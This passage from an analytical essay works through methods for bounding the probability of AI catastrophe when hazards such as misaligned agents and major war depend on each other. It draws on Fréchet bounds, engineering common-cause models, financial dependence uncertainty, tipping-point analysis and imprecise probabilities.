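which runs from 0.08 if the catastrophes never coincide to 0.32 if they coincide as often as possible. Positive dependence then lowers the chance of any catastrophe while raising the expected damage. An analyst who reports only one of these figures could draw the wrong conclusion about whether the dependence matters.

### The range in the running example

With P(A) = 0.10 and P(B) = 0.20, the overlap π lies between 0 and 0.10. The marginals also leave P(A given B) anywhere from 0 to 0.5, and P(B given A) anywhere from 0 to 1. They say nothing about r11, which can be any probability at all. Putting both ranges into T = 0.004 + π(r11 − 0.03) gives

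**0.001 ≤ T ≤ 0.101.**

The upper end is the worst case that takes 29 decades without a catastrophe to exclude. The lower end has the same overlap, π = 0.10, but r11 is zero, so the only remaining risk is the 0.001 from decades with conflict alone.

If the hazards were independent, π would be 0.02 and T would lie between 0.0034 and 0.0234. Assuming independence therefore lowers the upper bound on T by more than three quarters, without any evidence about what happens when the hazards occur together. Knowing r11 but not π would also leave a wide range. With r11 = 0.50, for instance, T could be anything from 0.004 to 0.051.

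Experts may prefer to express the dependence as a correlation, but not every correlation is possible. Ferson and colleagues describe a method that scores each event 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and correlates the scores. For their example of two events with probabilities 0.29 and 0.22, the correlation has to lie between −0.339 and 0.831. Someone who entered −1 would get a joint probability of −0.124. In the running example, the same method gives

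π = 0.02 + 0.12 × correlation,

and the Fréchet bounds restrict the correlation to between about −0.17 and 0.67. An expert who puts it at 0.8 has given an answer that contradicts the marginals. An expert who puts it at 0.25, which sounds modest, has raised the overlap from 0.02 to 0.05.

### More than two hazards

With more hazards, the marginals settle much less. The probabilities of the 2^n combinations of n hazards must add up to 1, and the n marginals fix n more relations between them, so the number still undetermined is

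**2^n − n − 1.**

That is 1 for two hazards, 26 for five and 1,013 for ten, not counting the response probabilities.

The bounds are also loose for simple questions. Suppose ten hazards each have probability 0.1 per decade. The chance that at least two are present in the same decade can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. It is 0 if no two hazards ever share a decade, because every decade then has exactly one. It is 0.5 if the hazards always come in pairs and no two pairs share a decade, because half of all decades then have two hazards and the rest have none. If the hazards were independent, the chance would be 0.26. Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, derives a general formula for the limits on the chance of at least k events out of n, which gives the same 0 and 0.5 here. The proof draws the events as layers over a line of length 1, as in the two-event case,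 and rearranges the layers until no further improvement is possible.

For other combinations of events, the standard method comes from Theodore Hailperin, who in 1965 recast Boole's problem as a linear program. The unknowns are the probabilities of the 2^n possible combinations of n hazards. They cannot be negative, they add up to 1, and those that include a given hazard add up to its marginal probability. The probability to be bounded, such as the chance of at least one catastrophe, is also a sum of some of the unknowns. A computer then finds the largest and smallest values of that sum that the constraints allow. Free software can do this, including a package for the statistical language R described in *Probability bounds of logical expressions*.

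A further advantage of the method is that extra knowledge simply adds another equation, or an inequality if the knowledge is only a range. Data on pairs of hazards are an obvious candidate, and they can help a lot. Take three events with probability 0.1 each. The marginals alone put the chance of at least one between 0.1 and 0.3. Now suppose someone has established that each pair occurs together with probability 0.03. Adding the three marginals counts each pair's overlap twice, and correcting for that gives

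P(at least one) = 0.3 − 0.09 + P(all three) = 0.21 + P(all three).

The three events cannot all occur together more often than any two of them do, so P(all three) is between 0 and 0.03, and the probability of at least one is between 0.21 and 0.24. That range is 0.03 wide, down from 0.20, and it excludes 0.271, the result of assuming independence.

For ten hazards there are 45 pairs, so complete data on pairs would still leave 968 of the 1,013 joint terms undetermined. Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra prove in *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard* that finding the tightest range for the union is also NP-hard, even when the data cover only single events and pairs. No generally fast method is known for NP-hard problems. Slightly looser bounds take much less computation. Yang, Alajaji and Takahara, in *Linear Programming Bounds on the Union Probability*, use single and pairwise probabilities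 in a smaller linear program, which for twenty events has 3,441 unknowns instead of more than a million. Its bounds are the tightest possible for up to five events. An AI risk model with a handful of routes is small enough for any of these methods, so the main difficulty is getting the pairwise data.

### Probability bounds analysis in engineering

Engineers often describe a system's failure with a fault tree, a diagram that combines component failures using "and" and "or". They usually assume that the components fail independently and calculate a single probability. Probability bounds analysis replaces single numbers with ranges wherever the analyst doesn't know enough to justify a precise value. It can also enclose a whole probability distribution between an upper and a lower curve.

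Ferson and colleagues demonstrate the method on a pump that fills a tank with compressed air. A pressure switch should stop the pump when the tank is full, and a timer should trigger an emergency shutdown if the switch fails. The tank ruptures if it is faulty, if the relay that powers the pump's motor fails, or if the pressure switch and the emergency shutdown both fail. The table gives the probability of a rupture, per million uses, under several assumptions.

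| What the analyst assumes | Ruptures per million uses |
|---|---|
| All components fail independently | about 35 |
| A weak correlation (0.15) between the switch and the shutdown; nothing about the motor relay's dependence on them | 34.99 to 35.04 |
| The same, but nothing about the switch and the shutdown either | 35 to 135 |
| Nothing about any dependence | 30 to 140 |

Nearly all the width of the bounds comes from the "and" that joins failure of the pressure switch with failure of the shutdown. The switch fails about 100 times per million uses, and the shutdown as a whole fails somewhat more often. If the two are independent, they fail together about once in 60 million uses, which is negligible. If a fire or a shared manufacturing fault disables both, they could fail together up to 100 times per million uses. Dependence between the motor relay and the rest, which are joined by an "or",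 hardly affects the width.

This pattern holds when probabilities are small. Assuming independence puts the probability that at least one event happens near its upper limit, which is cautious, but it puts the probability that both happen near its lower limit, which is optimistic. The interaction between AI routes depends on the probability of two hazards happening together, so independence is a poor default for it. Ferson and colleagues recommend making no assumption about dependence by default, and assuming independence or anything else that narrows the range only where the analyst can justify it.

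### Dependence uncertainty in finance

Banks and insurers face the same problem because they must hold capital against the total of many losses. They call it dependence uncertainty. *Probability of worthwhile effect of monotone-response treatments* (2026), which applies the idea to treatment effects, defines it as knowing the marginal distribution of each variable but not how the variables are related.

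Value-at-risk, a common measure of financial risk, is the loss that a portfolio exceeds only a given percentage of the time, such as 5 percent for the 95 percent level. Under perfect dependence, in which all the losses rise and fall together, the value-at-risk of the total is the sum of the separate values, but other forms of dependence can make it higher. According to Rüschendorf and colleagues, the discovery that perfect dependence is not the worst case surprised practitioners and led them to rethink basic recommendations for regulation.

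Adding the values-at-risk of separate investments can understate the value-at-risk of the total. In a small example, two investments each lose 1 million with probability 0.04 and otherwise lose nothing. The 95 percent value-at-risk of each is zero, because a loss happens less than 5 percent of the time. If the losses always coincide, the chance of any loss is still 0.04 and the value-at-risk of the total is also zero. If they never coincide, the chance of a loss is 0.08 and the value-at-risk of the total is 1 million. The union bound still holds, since 0.08 is exactly the sum of the two probabilities, but it limits only the probability of a loss, so the summed values-at-risk can still be too low.

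Bernard and Vanduffel (2015), in *A New Approach to Assessing Model Risk in High Dimensions*, asked how much partial knowledge of the dependence would help. They took 20 risks, each following a standard bell curve, and compared three states of knowledge. In the first, the analyst knows the risks are independent. In the second, the analyst assumes independence only when every risk is between its 0.05th and 99.95th percentiles, which happens about 98 percent of the time. In the third, the analyst knows only the separate distributions.

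| Level of value-at-risk | Independence known | Model trusted in 98% of cases | Dependence unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7.4 | 7.3 to 8.1 | −2.2 to 41.3 |
| 99.5% | 11.5 | 11.4 to 30.4 | −0.3 to 57.8 |
| 99.95% | 14.7 | 14.6 to 71.0 | 0.0 to 71.1 |

Trusting the model in 98 percent of cases nearly determines the answer at the 95 percent level. At the 99.95 percent level, it lowers the worst case only from 71.1 to 71.0, because the extreme losses all fall in the 2 percent of cases where the model is not trusted.

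For AI, this is the most discouraging result in the finance literature. Researchers could learn a lot about how misuse, conflict and misbehaving AI systems vary together in ordinary years, yet barely lower the upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe. The analogy is not exact, because the 20 risks add up to a total loss and AI hazards need not combine that way. Still, it suggests checking whether any new data on dependence cover the conditions in which a catastrophe would happen.

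Finance researchers are still refining these bounds. *Static marginal expected shortfall* (2025) derives them for a measure of systemic risk, a firm's average loss when the whole system is doing badly. *Hidden Dependence and Aggregate Tail Risk* (2026) proves that the search for the worst case can be limited to a particular class of joint distributions. Both results make the range easier to compute, but neither narrows it without further information.

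### Are the bounds too wide to be useful?

The ends of a range such as 0.001 to 0.101 differ by a factor of about a hundred, so some readers may object that it is useless. Ferson and colleagues quote a reply by the engineer Robert Williamson, who conceded that such bounds can quickly become loose. He took this as a sign of how dangerous it is to assume independence just to get a single number. If the range is as tight as the inputs allow, narrowing it requires evidence about the probabilities or the dependence.

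The reply is right, but it does not make the range more informative. Hardly anyone believes that misaligned agents will appear only in decades of major conflict and then always cause a catastrophe, as the upper limit requires. But someone who rejects that scenario has an opinion about the dependence or about r11. If they state that opinion as an explicit assumption, the range narrows and others can dispute the assumption. The range does not justify taking its midpoint, about 0.05, as a best estimate, because the marginals give no reason to prefer the middle to either end.

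The bounds can also be narrow. The range for the union of the two catastrophes, 0.05 to 0.08, would be precise enough for most purposes. The range for T narrows when one hazard is rare, because the overlap cannot be more probable than the rarer hazard. If P(B) in the running example were 0.01 instead of 0.20, and the response probabilities stayed the same, T could not exceed 0.0118, whatever r11 was. Halving P(B) to 0.10 would lower the upper limit only from 0.101 to 0.100, because every decade with misaligned agents could still include a conflict.

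## Which assumptions narrow the range, and which would change a decision?

Given only the separate probabilities, T, the total chance of catastrophe in the running example, could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.101 per decade. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about the overlap π, r11, or both. Some assumptions that sound substantial leave the upper end unchanged. Whether a narrower range is useful depends on the decision. For example, a government that tolerates a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per decade needs to know only whether T is above or below 0.01.

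### Adding assumptions one at a time

Monotonicity is the mildest of the usual assumptions. Under monotonicity, adding a hazard never makes a catastrophe less likely, so r11 is at least as large as r10 and r01. In the running example, r11 is therefore at least 0.02, and the lowest possible T is 0.004 + 0.10 × (0.02 − 0.03) = 0.003.

A slightly stronger assumption, that the interaction contrast is not negative, implies that r11 is at least 0.03 and T is at least 0.004.

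The table adds other assumptions, including two caps. One limits P(B given A), the chance of a major conflict in a decade with misaligned agents, to 0.4, so π is at most 0.04. The other limits r11 to 0.2.

| Assumption | Lowest T | Highest T |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| The hazards coincide at least as often as by chance (π ≥ 0.02) | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| Monotonicity (r11 ≥ 0.02) | 0.003 | 0.101 |
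| Non-negative contrast (r11 ≥ 0.03) | 0.004 | 0.101 |
| P(B given A) ≤ 0.4 | 0.0028 | 0.0428 |
| r11 ≤ 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| Both caps | 0.0028 | 0.0108 |
| Both caps and non-negative contrast | 0.004 | 0.0108 |

Each end of the range is the value in one possible world, and an assumption moves that end only if it rules that world out. In the world at the upper end, every decade with misaligned agents also has a major conflict, and the combination always ends in catastrophe. Monotonicity and a non-negative contrast both allow this world, because they set only a lower limit on the joint danger. Excluding it requires an upper limit on π or r11.

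At the lower end of the range, misaligned agents and war are each dangerous alone but harmless together, which the sign assumptions rule out. The cap on P(B given A) narrows the range from both ends, because a smaller overlap shrinks the interaction term whether the term adds to or subtracts from the risk.

Assuming the opposite sign, that the contrast is zero or less, would impose drastic caps of 0.03 on r11 and 0.004 on T. But that assumes an answer to the question at issue, which is whether war and misaligned agents are worse together.

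The sign assumptions don't change the decision for the government with the 1 percent tolerance, because the range for T still includes 0.01. They would matter to a government that tolerated only 0.35 percent, because if the contrast is non-negative, the risk exceeds that level whatever the values of π and r11. Sign assumptions can therefore show that a risk is unacceptable, but showing that it is acceptable requires caps. With the two caps in the table, the highest T is 0.0108, slightly above the 1 percent tolerance. Lowering the cap on r11 from 0.2 to 0.18 would reduce the highest T to exactly 0.01.

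Jackson and colleagues make a similar distinction between uses of AI risk models. Enforcing a risk threshold may call for conservative, upper-bound estimates, while a lower bound can be enough to decide which safety measures to put first. They also report that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios.

A model can also include a cap that no one has argued for. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, is stricter than most about dependence and never assumes without evidence that safety controls or pathways to harm are independent. When the overlap between pathways is unknown, it recommends the sum of their expected losses as a safe upper bound. The bound is valid within the framework because the combined loss from two pathways is set equal to the larger of their separate losses. The bound can fail if two catastrophes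 compound each other's damage.

### What could justify a cap?

The cap on P(B given A) is the easier assumption to argue about, because forecasters can debate it like any other forecast. Since P(B) is 0.20, a cap of 0.4 means that a decade with misaligned agents is at most twice as likely to contain a major conflict as the average decade.

A cap on r11 has to be based on what would still prevent a catastrophe when both hazards are present. One approach is to count barriers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) discusses defence in depth, which means stacking several protections so that the system stays safe if some of them fail. Suppose three barriers stand between misaligned agents and a catastrophe, and each fails with probability 0.27, independently of the others. All three then fail with probability 0.02, which is the value of r10. A war that disabled one barrier would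 raise this to 0.07, and a war that disabled two would raise it to 0.27. On this model, capping r11 at 0.2 assumes that a war would disable at most one barrier.

The model assumes that the barriers fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* questions that assumption for alignment techniques. If the three barriers instead shared a single weakness and always failed together, with probability 0.02, losing one or two of them to a war would make no difference. But a war that exposed the shared weakness would raise r11 to 1. Anyone who proposes a cap on r11 therefore needs a view on how the barriers fail, and peacetime experience of r10 is compatible with both independent and shared failure.

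### What a common cause implies

The cap of 0.4 may look generous, but a fairly ordinary common cause would break it. Suppose an intense AI race has a probability of 0.1 per decade. With the race, A has probability 0.55 and B has probability 0.65. Without it, they have probabilities 0.05 and 0.15. The averages are still P(A) = 0.10 and P(B) = 0.20. If the hazards are independent once we know whether there is a race, then

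π = 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0425.

This is about twice the 0.02 that full independence would give, and it makes P(B given A) 0.425. An analyst who adopted the cap would have unintentionally ruled out this race.

If the race has probability q, the excess over independence is q(1 − q) times the amount the race adds to the probability of A, times the amount it adds to the probability of B. Here that is 0.09 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.0225. Because the two effects multiply, halving both cuts the excess to a quarter and lowers π to about 0.026, so a real but weak common cause can make little difference.

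Most of the narrowing comes from the assumption that nothing besides the race links the hazards. Suppose an analyst accepts every number about the race but makes no assumption about how the hazards are related in decades with or without one. The probability of both hazards can then range from 0.20 to 0.55 in decades with a race and from 0 to 0.05 in decades without one. Averaging gives an overlap between 0.02 and 0.10, and the range for T returns to 0.001 to 0.101. If war hastens the deployment of unaligned systems, as Kempkey and colleagues suggest, the hazards remain linked within both kinds of decade, and the overlap of 0.0425 is too low.

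Even if we accept 0.0425, it says nothing about r11. T could still be anywhere from about 0.003 to 0.045.

### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers have long used a simpler version of the same idea. Nuclear plants have redundant parts, such as two emergency pumps where one would be enough, but a shared fault can disable both. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline on modelling such faults to the *Reactor Safety Study*, which the US nuclear regulator published in 1975.

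The beta-factor model splits each component's failure probability Q into two parts. A fraction β of its failures come from causes that disable every component in the group, and the rest happen independently. For two components,

**P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².**

The shared fault corresponds to the race, except that it always produces both failures. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, the documentation for an engineering program, explicitly assumes that every component in the group fails at once when the common cause occurs.

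Under IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, engineers answer a checklist about design and operation, then convert the score into a value of β between 0.5 and 10 percent. Nuclear analysts without data on a particular component have often started from about 10 percent. The table shows how such values affect two components that each fail once in a thousand demands.

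| β | Joint failures per million demands | Multiple of the independent value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 6 | 6 |
| 2% | 21 | 21 |
| 10% | 101 | 101 |

Even a small common cause accounts for most joint failures of reliable parts, because independent failures almost never coincide. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, makes the same point about pairs of protective barriers. It recommends building them on different technologies, signal paths and power sources, so one fault is less likely to defeat both.

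The hazards in the running example are much more common than pump failures, so they coincide by chance more often and β matters less. If a shared shock accounted for 10 percent of the decades with misaligned agents and always brought a major conflict too, π would rise only from 0.02 to about 0.027. The share would have to be about 30 percent, three times the top of the published range, for π to match the race's 0.0425.

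The comparison is only arithmetic. Engineers can fit these models because components fail often enough to count. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) estimates common-cause parameters from failure data through 2020. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that risk assessments for commercial nuclear plants now mostly use richer models. In the alpha-factor model, for example, each parameter is the share of failure events in which a given number of components failed. Nobody has a comparable count of decades with misaligned agents, and a β estimated from pump failures would not be evidence about wars.

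The engineering models also end at the joint failure. If a system needs at least one of its two pumps, it fails when both do, so the analyst has no further response probability to estimate. With A and B, that probability, r11, would still be unknown.

### How dangerous would the combination have to be?

An analyst who can't say what r11 is may still be able to say whether it is above some level. A tipping-point analysis finds the level that matters by starting from the decision and working out what values of the unknowns would change it.

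For a tolerance of 1 percent per decade, set T equal to 0.01 and solve:

**r11 = 0.03 + 0.006/π.**

The table gives the value of r11 at which T reaches the tolerance, along with the results for a stricter and a looser one.

| Overlap π | Tolerance 0.5% | Tolerance 1% | Tolerance 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (independence) | 0.08 | 0.33 | none |
| 0.0425 (intense race) | 0.05 | 0.17 | none |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
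| 0.10 (the maximum) | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

"None" means that T would stay below the tolerance even if catastrophe were certain whenever the hazards coincide. At a tolerance of 1 percent, this happens when π is below about 0.006.

A clean record could not distinguish between the combinations in the 1 percent column, which lie on the ridge. The decision only requires knowing which side of that curve the world is on, which is much easier to determine. If r11 is below 0.09, T is within the tolerance whatever the overlap. If r11 is 0.5 or more, any overlap above 0.013 puts T over the tolerance, and chance alone would produce more overlap than that. Two experts who put r11 at 0.5 and 0.9 should therefore agree about this decision unless the hazards hardly ever coincide. Experts who put it at 0.1 and 0.2 may disagree about the decision if they think the overlap is around 0.05.

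The tipping point also depends on the inputs treated as known. Doubling r10 from 0.02 to 0.04 would lower the tipping point at π = 0.05 only from 0.15 to 0.13. But if r10 were 0.08, the separate terms alone would add up to 0.01, and the government would have reached its tolerance without any interaction. It makes sense to check the separate risks first, because if they are already too high, r11 won't change the decision.

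The result depends heavily on the tolerance, which is a political choice. At a tolerance of 5 percent, only an extreme combination of large overlap and high r11 changes the decision. At 0.5 percent, r11 has to exceed the additive value of 0.03 by only 0.01 to 0.05 for the overlaps in the table, so nearly any serious interaction changes the decision.

### What a simulation can miss

Risk analysts often use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws random values for the uncertain inputs thousands of times and collects the results. Most software draws the inputs independently by default.

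Suppose an analyst simulates the running example by drawing A and B independently, so π is 0.02, and drawing r11 uniformly from 0 to 0.2. T then varies between 0.0034 and 0.0074. Even in a million runs, T never exceeds 1 percent, so the analyst reports that the risk is within the tolerance. But with the same range for r11 and the largest possible overlap, T could be 0.021. Running more simulations would not reveal this, because every run uses the same overlap.

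Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, asks how often the product of two quantities exceeds 14 when their separate distributions are fully known. A simulation that assumes independence gives 6.5 percent. If the dependence is unknown, the answer could be anywhere from 0 to 25 percent. Repeating the simulation with every correlation from −1 to +1 doesn't recover the whole range, because correlation measures only one kind of dependence. For the same reason, a measured correlation of zero does not establish independence.

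*Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) reports the same tendency in a decision about how many imported animals to test before letting a herd through inspection. The infection rate and the cost of an outbreak were known only within bounds, while the accuracy of the test had precise distributions. Of the eleven sets of assumptions about how these inputs depended on one another, those that ignored or simplified the dependence narrowed the range of plausible outcomes.

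An analyst could also let π vary in the simulation, but the result would then depend on the distributions chosen. If π is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.10, and r11 anywhere between 0 and 1, T exceeds 1 percent in about 74 percent of runs. If r11 is instead equally likely to fall in each factor of ten between 0.001 and 1, T exceeds 1 percent in about 25 percent of runs. Nothing known about AI favours either choice.

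Ferson asked a mailing list of risk analysts what can be said about the product of two numbers if one lies between 0.2 and 0.4, the other lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and nothing else is known about either. About two-thirds of the 55 who replied gave the range from 0.06 to 0.2. Almost a third recommended a probabilistic approach, mostly a simulation with uniform distributions, which makes values in the middle look more likely than values near the ends. Ferson objected that nothing in the question justified that. π and r11 pose nearly the same problem, since the risk also depends on their product.

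### Varying one input at a time

Another common check is to change one input, hold the others at their best estimates, and see how much the result changes. This check can fail badly when two unknowns multiply each other. Suppose the best estimates are π = 0.02 and r11 = 0.05, and the analyst considers values up to 0.10 for π and 0.20 for r11.

| T | r11 = 0.05 | r11 = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| π = 0.02 | 0.0044 | 0.0074 |
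| π = 0.10 | 0.0060 | 0.0210 |

Raising the overlap alone adds 0.0016 to T, and raising r11 alone adds 0.0030. Neither change takes T past 1 percent, and the two increases added together would bring it only to 0.0090. Raising both inputs at once brings T to 0.0210. The extra 0.0120 is the increase in π multiplied by the increase in r11. This product is also an interaction contrast, but between two of the analyst's inputs, and varying one input at a time can never show it.

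The starting values can hide the importance of both unknowns. The interaction term is zero if either of its factors is zero, so an analyst who started from π = 0 and r11 = 0.03 and varied one unknown at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

Jackson and colleagues want measures of a risk model's quality that don't require observed catastrophes. They suggest, for example, that if the result hardly responds to large changes in an input, errors in that input may matter less. They are right to say "may". In the running example, an input can look harmless only because the analyst has set another input to a value that switches off the first one's effect.

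With two unknowns, the remedy is easy because T is linear in each when the other is held fixed, so its extremes always lie at the four corners of the table. The number of corners doubles with each further unknown, to 1,024 for ten and more than a billion for thirty. In *Whereof one cannot speak*, Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya warn that this growth makes a comprehensive sensitivity study impossible when many variables and assumptions are in question, and they propose calculating bounds directly instead.

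### The E-value

Medical researchers use a close relative of tipping-point analysis when they suspect that a hidden common cause explains an association. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced it in 2017 as the E-value. Suppose people with some exposure have RR times the disease risk of people without it. The E-value is the smallest strength that an unmeasured confounder would need, in its links with both the exposure and the disease, to account for the whole of that ratio:

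**E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).**

The formula for E comes from the largest ratio a confounder can produce. If the confounder is k times as common among exposed people and multiplies the risk of disease by m, that ratio is km/(k + m − 1). When k and m are equal, E is the value they must have for the ratio to reach RR.

In the example with the intense race, misaligned agents are present in 21 percent of decades with a major conflict and 7 percent of decades without one. The ratio is about 3.0, and its E-value is about 5.4. Someone who saw only this association might think that war causes the deployment of misaligned agents. For an intense race to explain the whole association, it would have to be at least 5.4 times as common in decades with a conflict as in decades without one, and multiply the chance of misaligned agents by at least 5.4, or be weaker on one count and stronger on the other. The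 example contains no direct effect of war, so the race must explain the whole association, and its two figures, 7.4 and 11, are both above 5.4.

The two strengths trade off much as π and r11 do along the tipping curve. Both calculations show how extreme the unknowns would have to be, but other evidence is needed to judge whether they are that extreme. The E-value also requires an observed ratio. One could eventually be available for the dependence between hazards, if enough periods with and without them accumulate, but not for r11 while there are no catastrophes to count. Tipping-point analysis is therefore more useful here, because it starts from a tolerance and not from an observed effect.

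### Dependence in current AI risk models

SaferAI, an organisation that develops methods for managing AI risk, has done much of the recent quantitative work. Its review, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, finds that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between the probabilities of different events. It gives the example of a system that detects phishing (fake messages used to steal passwords). A naive model treats each attack as independent, but attackers learn from their failures, so the model understates the chance that an attack eventually gets through.

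The review points to *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) as one way to do better. The paper divides a process into stages and links their failures with copulas and with Markov chains, in which the outcome of each stage depends on the one before. Where data on AI are lacking, it borrows distributions from similar processes. Its worked example is a delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and drives them to customers. Such a business can observe its stages failing together, but nobody can observe this for the routes to an AI catastrophe.

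*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's own method, which uses Bayesian networks. A shared influence, such as an attacker's skill, is represented as a common parent of the steps it affects, just as the race is in the running example. The method allows for copulas where no explicit cause can be found, but the team left them out of its cyber models for simplicity.

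*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes those models in detail. In them, an attack succeeds only if every step does. For each step, experts estimate the chance of success given that the previous step succeeded and given the AI system's score on a test of hacking ability. Multiplying these conditional probabilities is valid even if the steps are strongly dependent, because the experts' estimates already include that dependence. Conditioning on the test score also captures some of the tendency of AI capabilities to rise together.

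When an attacker needs only one of two techniques to work, the models again treat the techniques as independent. If each works 30 percent of the time, this gives the attacker a 51 percent chance of success, whereas the Fréchet bounds, which don't assume independence, allow anything from 30 to 60 percent. If the same defence stops both techniques, 51 percent is too high.

The estimate could also be too low. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure how the number of attackers varies with the chance of success, although more people would probably attempt an attack that was likely to work. Suppose there are equal chances of 100 attackers who each succeed 10 percent of the time and 300 who each succeed 30 percent of the time. Multiplying the averages gives 40 successful attacks, but the true average is 50. The simulation does preserve one kind of dependence. Each run takes all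 its inputs from a single expert, so if that expert is pessimistic about several inputs, the run uses those pessimistic values together.

All nine cyber models concern misuse, so none contains a probability like r11 for two different routes. Sienicki and Sienicki write down a combined score for four routes, including misalignment and misuse, without assuming that the routes are independent. Three inputs enter all four scores, which gives the routes common causes. But the whole interaction is in the function that combines the scores, which they leave unspecified.

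*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to decide when an AI system's risk has crossed a threshold. It leaves open whether researchers should build one large network or several, perhaps one for each class of threshold. This choice matters a great deal for interactions. If misalignment and conflict are in separate networks, neither network has an entry for what happens when both occur, and adding up their results makes the same assumption as an expert who estimates misalignment risk for a world at peace. A single network would at least have an entry for the combination, even with no data to fill it.

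Standard Bayesian networks also cannot represent hazards that cause each other, because they do not allow feedback loops, as Jackson and colleagues note. A war might speed up the deployment of misaligned agents, and misaligned agents might help to start a war, but the arrow between them can point only one way. Modellers can handle this by dividing the decade into shorter periods, so that war in one year affects AI in the next and vice versa. Each period then adds more conditional probabilities that someone has to supply.

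## Can imprecise probabilities express the ignorance and still learn?

A Bayesian network, like any model that uses single probabilities, needs someone to supply a value for r11. An analyst with no basis for choosing one value can instead keep every value the evidence allows and calculate with all of them. The result is a credal set, a set of probability distributions that represents incomplete knowledge. Peter Walley developed much of the theory in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). Credal sets express ignorance well, but it is harder to build one that also becomes more precise with new evidence.

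### Lower and upper probabilities

The lower probability of an event is its smallest probability under any distribution in the set, and the upper probability is its largest. In the running example, the set contains every combination of an overlap π from 0 to 0.10 with an r11 from 0 to 1. An AI catastrophe therefore has a lower probability of 0.001 and an upper probability of 0.101.

Walley interpreted these numbers as betting rates. If a ticket pays $1,000 when the event happens, someone with this credal set would buy it for less than $1 and sell it for more than $101, but would do neither at prices in between. Someone with a single probability has a single price, so they are always willing to take one side of the bet.

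The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) motivates the approach with two coins. One is known to be fair and has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, while nothing is known about the other. A precise approach will usually give heads a probability of 0.5 for both. A credal set can give 0.5 for the first coin and the whole range from 0 to 1 for the second.

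Many people treat known and unknown odds differently. In a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. People often prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but prefer betting on "blue or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more probable than blue and the second implies the opposite, so no single set of probabilities fits both. Both choices make sense for someone who wants to avoid unknown odds.

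A pair of lower and upper probabilities contains less information than the set of distributions it summarises. In the running example, the chance of misaligned agents with a war and the chance of misaligned agents without one can each be anywhere from 0 to 0.10, but they add to exactly 0.10 in every distribution in the set. Someone who kept only the two intervals would not know that the chances add to 0.10.

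### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model shows how a credal set can learn. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, derives it from ordinary Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantity, and updates it with data to get a posterior. For an unknown chance, a convenient prior has an expected value t and a strength s, which is the number of observations the prior is worth. After a events in n trials, the new expected value is

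(a + st)/(n + s).

The model fixes s and lets t take every value between 0 and 1. Before any data, the chance of the event could be anything. After n trials without an event, it lies in the interval

**[0, s/(n + s)].**

The table applies this to the chance of a catastrophe in the next decade.

| Decades without a catastrophe | Upper probability, s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
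| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 29 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 299 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.03 |

The width of the interval halves after s observations. Bernard suggests setting s to 1 or 2. With s close to zero, a single decade without a catastrophe would make the analyst almost certain that one could never happen, and with a very large s the analyst would hardly learn at all. A value of 1 is just large enough for the interval to match the standard confidence limits for the next observation. It also reproduces the rule that Littlewood and Strigini derived for an observer with no prior opinion about a program's reliability.

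The imprecise model's interval does not depend on how the analyst divides up the outcomes. A uniform prior treats all the listed outcomes alike, so its answer changes with the list. After seven decades without a catastrophe, it gives a probability of 1/9 for a catastrophe in the next decade if the list is "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", but 2/10 if the list separates misalignment catastrophes from conflict catastrophes.

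The choice of s matters most when an event has never happened. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) gives the example of a system with four redundant components. Of 36 recorded failure events, 35 involved one component, one involved two, and none involved three or four. The analyst had expected all four to fail in 0.5 percent of events. With s = 2, the estimate falls to less than 0.03 percent, which Troffaes and colleagues consider far too large a drop on so little evidence. A uniform prior would give 2.5 percent, about a hundred times the estimate with s = 2.

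They recommend using a range of values for s and choosing its upper end by asking how many single failures it would take to halve the upper probability of a multiple failure. Their answer for this system is 10. With s = 10, seven decades without a catastrophe would still leave an upper probability of 0.59 for a catastrophe in the next decade.

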